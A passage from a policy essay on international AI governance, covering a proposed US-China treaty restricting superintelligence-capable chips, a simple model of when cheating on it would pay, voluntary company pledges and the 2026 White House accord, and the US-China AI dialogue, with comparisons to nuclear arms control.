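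An Executive Council would govern the treaty, at first with only the United States and China as members. It could take new measures only if both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The arrangement between these two powers comes close to negarchy, because they would accept the same limits, each could look for violations by the other, and neither would be in command. They would have much more power over everyone else than over each other. Only parties to the treaty could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence, and the United States and China would set the rules without the other parties being able to outvote them.

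Scher and colleagues concede that an authoritarian government could misuse the systems for tracking chips and researchers. They think the present course is worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. The coalition they propose would not build advanced AI itself, unlike the international project that MacAskill describes, so nobody could seize power by capturing its model. But they suggest a globally monitored development project might be one of the conditions for lifting the restrictions.

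Enforcement would begin with diplomacy, sanctions and limits on chip exports. If these failed, members could act to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the forbidden work. The treaty would then rely on the same kinds of attack as MAIM, but to enforce a published limit and after the offender had had a chance to explain itself. The draft still has the veto problem that Baruch raised. The council approves inspections prompted by suspicion and decides by consensus, so either power could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each power's freedom to gather intelligence on the other.

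A small country would gain little by leaving the treaty, since it would lose its right to these chips and the remaining members would try to keep it from getting more. If the United States or China left, however, the coalition would lose half its council and one of the two powers it relies on to enforce the rules, and the other power would probably resume its own work. The treaty would then end much as the ABM Treaty did, but without a settled balance like that of submarines and missiles to fall back on.

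### Whether cheating would pay

In the earlier test for breakout, G/L < p/(1 − p), G is the gain from successful cheating, L is the loss if others stop it, and p is the chance of timely detection.

The draft makes secret cheating difficult, but other governments could have very little time to respond. If a government expelled the inspectors from a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the chips could run at half speed and still pass the limit of 10²⁴ operations in less than six hours and reach a hundred times that number in 23 days. Other governments would know at once that something was wrong, but that would raise p only if they could act within weeks, rather than the year or so that Baruch had expected them to have. However, nobody knows how much training a superintelligence would take, and it may be far more than one data centre could do in a month. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem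 and note that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning to a decade or more. They decided against this because people would lose the use of existing AI.

The gain from cheating depends on what a government believes about superintelligence. Let c be the chance that it could control one, V what it would then gain, and D what it would lose if it failed. Then

G = cV − (1 − c)D.

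The table assumes that V is 100, D is 1,000 and L is 5. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Government's confidence that it could keep control | Expected gain from cheating | Chance of timely detection needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 | None |
| 95% | 45 | 90% |
| 99% | 89 | 95% |

A government that saw a one-in-ten chance of losing control of a superintelligence would have no reason to cheat on a treaty, even without inspectors, but one that was almost certain of keeping control would cheat unless inspection was very good. Evidence that a superintelligence would be hard to control could therefore help a treaty as much as better inspection. A convincing advance in safety could weaken the treaty, because it would make cheating more attractive.

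Suspicion could undo the benefit of a shared fear. If a government thinks its rival is about to build a superintelligence, it faces much of the loss D whether or not it cheats. It may prefer to take the risk itself, especially if it trusts its own engineers more than the rival's.

### Restraint inside states

A treaty would also have to bind the companies that build the leading systems. According to Ferguson, the American government required little of them by the middle of 2026. Trump signed an order on 2 June asking some developers to submit powerful new models for review 30 days before release, but they could decline. The federal centre for AI standards had a budget of 10 million dollars, which Ferguson says is less than a senior researcher at a leading company can earn.

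In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, a coordinated pace across the industry, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators without waiting for others, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

These pledges commit the two companies to let outsiders watch their work, but not to slow down. Evaluators who work in the building can learn things that an outside tester would miss, such as what a company plans to train next. But they restrain the company only if they can publish what they find or report it to someone with the power to intervene, and a company that gives access voluntarily can withdraw it.

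The White House accord followed on 29 September. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It does not limit what the companies may build or stop the president from asking them for military systems.

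Ferguson quotes the political scientist Andy Hall, who says industry regulation in the United States has worked when it had expert and independent assessment, a disadvantage for companies that stay out, participation broad enough to prevent free-riding, and a regulator, insurer or court that gives the judgements weight. The accord and the pledges provide some independent assessment, and the accord covers most of the leading American developers. But they create no clear disadvantage for companies that stay out and lack the outside authority that Hall considers necessary.

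The September promises are much weaker than the constitutional limits Deudney wants for his nuclear union, and they don't cover any Chinese developers. They could still help an international agreement, since evaluators inside a company can see things that satellite images don't show. Chinese officials would need a reason to trust those evaluators, perhaps a say in choosing them, and American officials would want the same for evaluators at Chinese companies.

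### The US-China dialogue

In late September, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI but could not agree on its name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after Trump's preferred term for AI, while the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Both governments said that it would deal with risks and benefits and that they would set up a channel for reporting incidents. The White House promised a meeting by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

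Officials from the two governments had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described the new AI dialogue between the United States and China in a speech in November 2026. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. The dialogue would also give either government a channel to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, in Mint, adds that he warned against illusions about the two countries' differences and expected progress at the coming summit in Shenzhen.

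Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. The Chinese account was more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that the Xinhua news agency quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement Bessent described.

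At the start of December, the known results were this spoken understanding and a warning channel that Bessent had said was still being prepared. It is unclear whether the dialogue has held a formal session of its own. Neither government has accepted a limit on training or chips, or agreed to let the other inspect anything.

The understanding on military AI would be hard to verify even if it were put in writing. An American satellite cannot show whether a Chinese officer or a computer approved a strike, and the two sides have not said publicly which military actions count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations unless governments set clear limits. An officer who approves every recommendation within seconds would satisfy the agreement's wording without restraining the machine.

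The incident channel is more promising because both governments would benefit from it and give up little. If an AI agent that no government had sent turned up in a Chinese power station, American officials could tell China it was not theirs before China decided how to respond. But neither government would be obliged to use the channel. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl nuclear accident for almost three days, and by then workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Later that year, governments adopted a convention that requires prompt notice of such accidents. The United States and China have published no agreement that creates a similar duty for AI, and an AI incident may leave less evidence for other countries to find.

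Larger commitments seem unlikely soon. Bessent said the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China, and VOA reports that Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence in a speech in Shenzhen.

### Whether agreement has to wait

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) suggest that a multilateral agreement is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of what they would gain by collective restraint. By analogy with nuclear weapons, AI stability would presumably mean that neither side could gain much by attacking or rushing ahead.

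Boudreaux and colleagues compare two nuclear proposals. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which bars most countries from acquiring nuclear weapons, succeeded because by then the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop these weapons from spreading. If this is right, China will not sign an AI treaty that locks in an American lead, and the United States will not give up that lead while it still hopes to use it.

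Their argument is persuasive when applied to an ambitious treaty such as MIRI's. Two governments that disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence will also disagree about how strict inspection must be and whether a treaty is worth having. Scher and colleagues themselves thought in 2025 that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to agree to a halt.

The ABM Treaty suggests that governments can develop a shared idea of stability while they negotiate. Talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, two years after Kosygin had objected to limiting defences, and led to the treaty within three years. Historians disagree about how far Soviet generals accepted the American theory behind it, but the Soviet government accepted the limits. The treaty might have taken much longer if Washington had waited for the two sides to agree on the theory.

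Smaller measures need even less agreement. The superpowers set up their direct communications link in 1963, when they still disagreed about missile defence. Scher and colleagues would also begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add stricter limits later. Some cooperation requires trust early on. Hatz describes a 2024 study by Jeffrey Ding, which found that governments need more trust to share complex nuclear safety technology, because explaining how it works can reveal secrets. A channel for communicating about incidents reveals less than joint testing of new models, so it is a sensible first step.

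Waiting is also risky. As chips spread and training methods improve, inspectors will have more places to search and smaller clusters to find, and governments may build secret facilities that do not exist today. American and Soviet leaders could take years to negotiate because neither side was likely to escape the other's missiles in the meantime, but governments negotiating over AI cannot count on staying equally vulnerable for that long.
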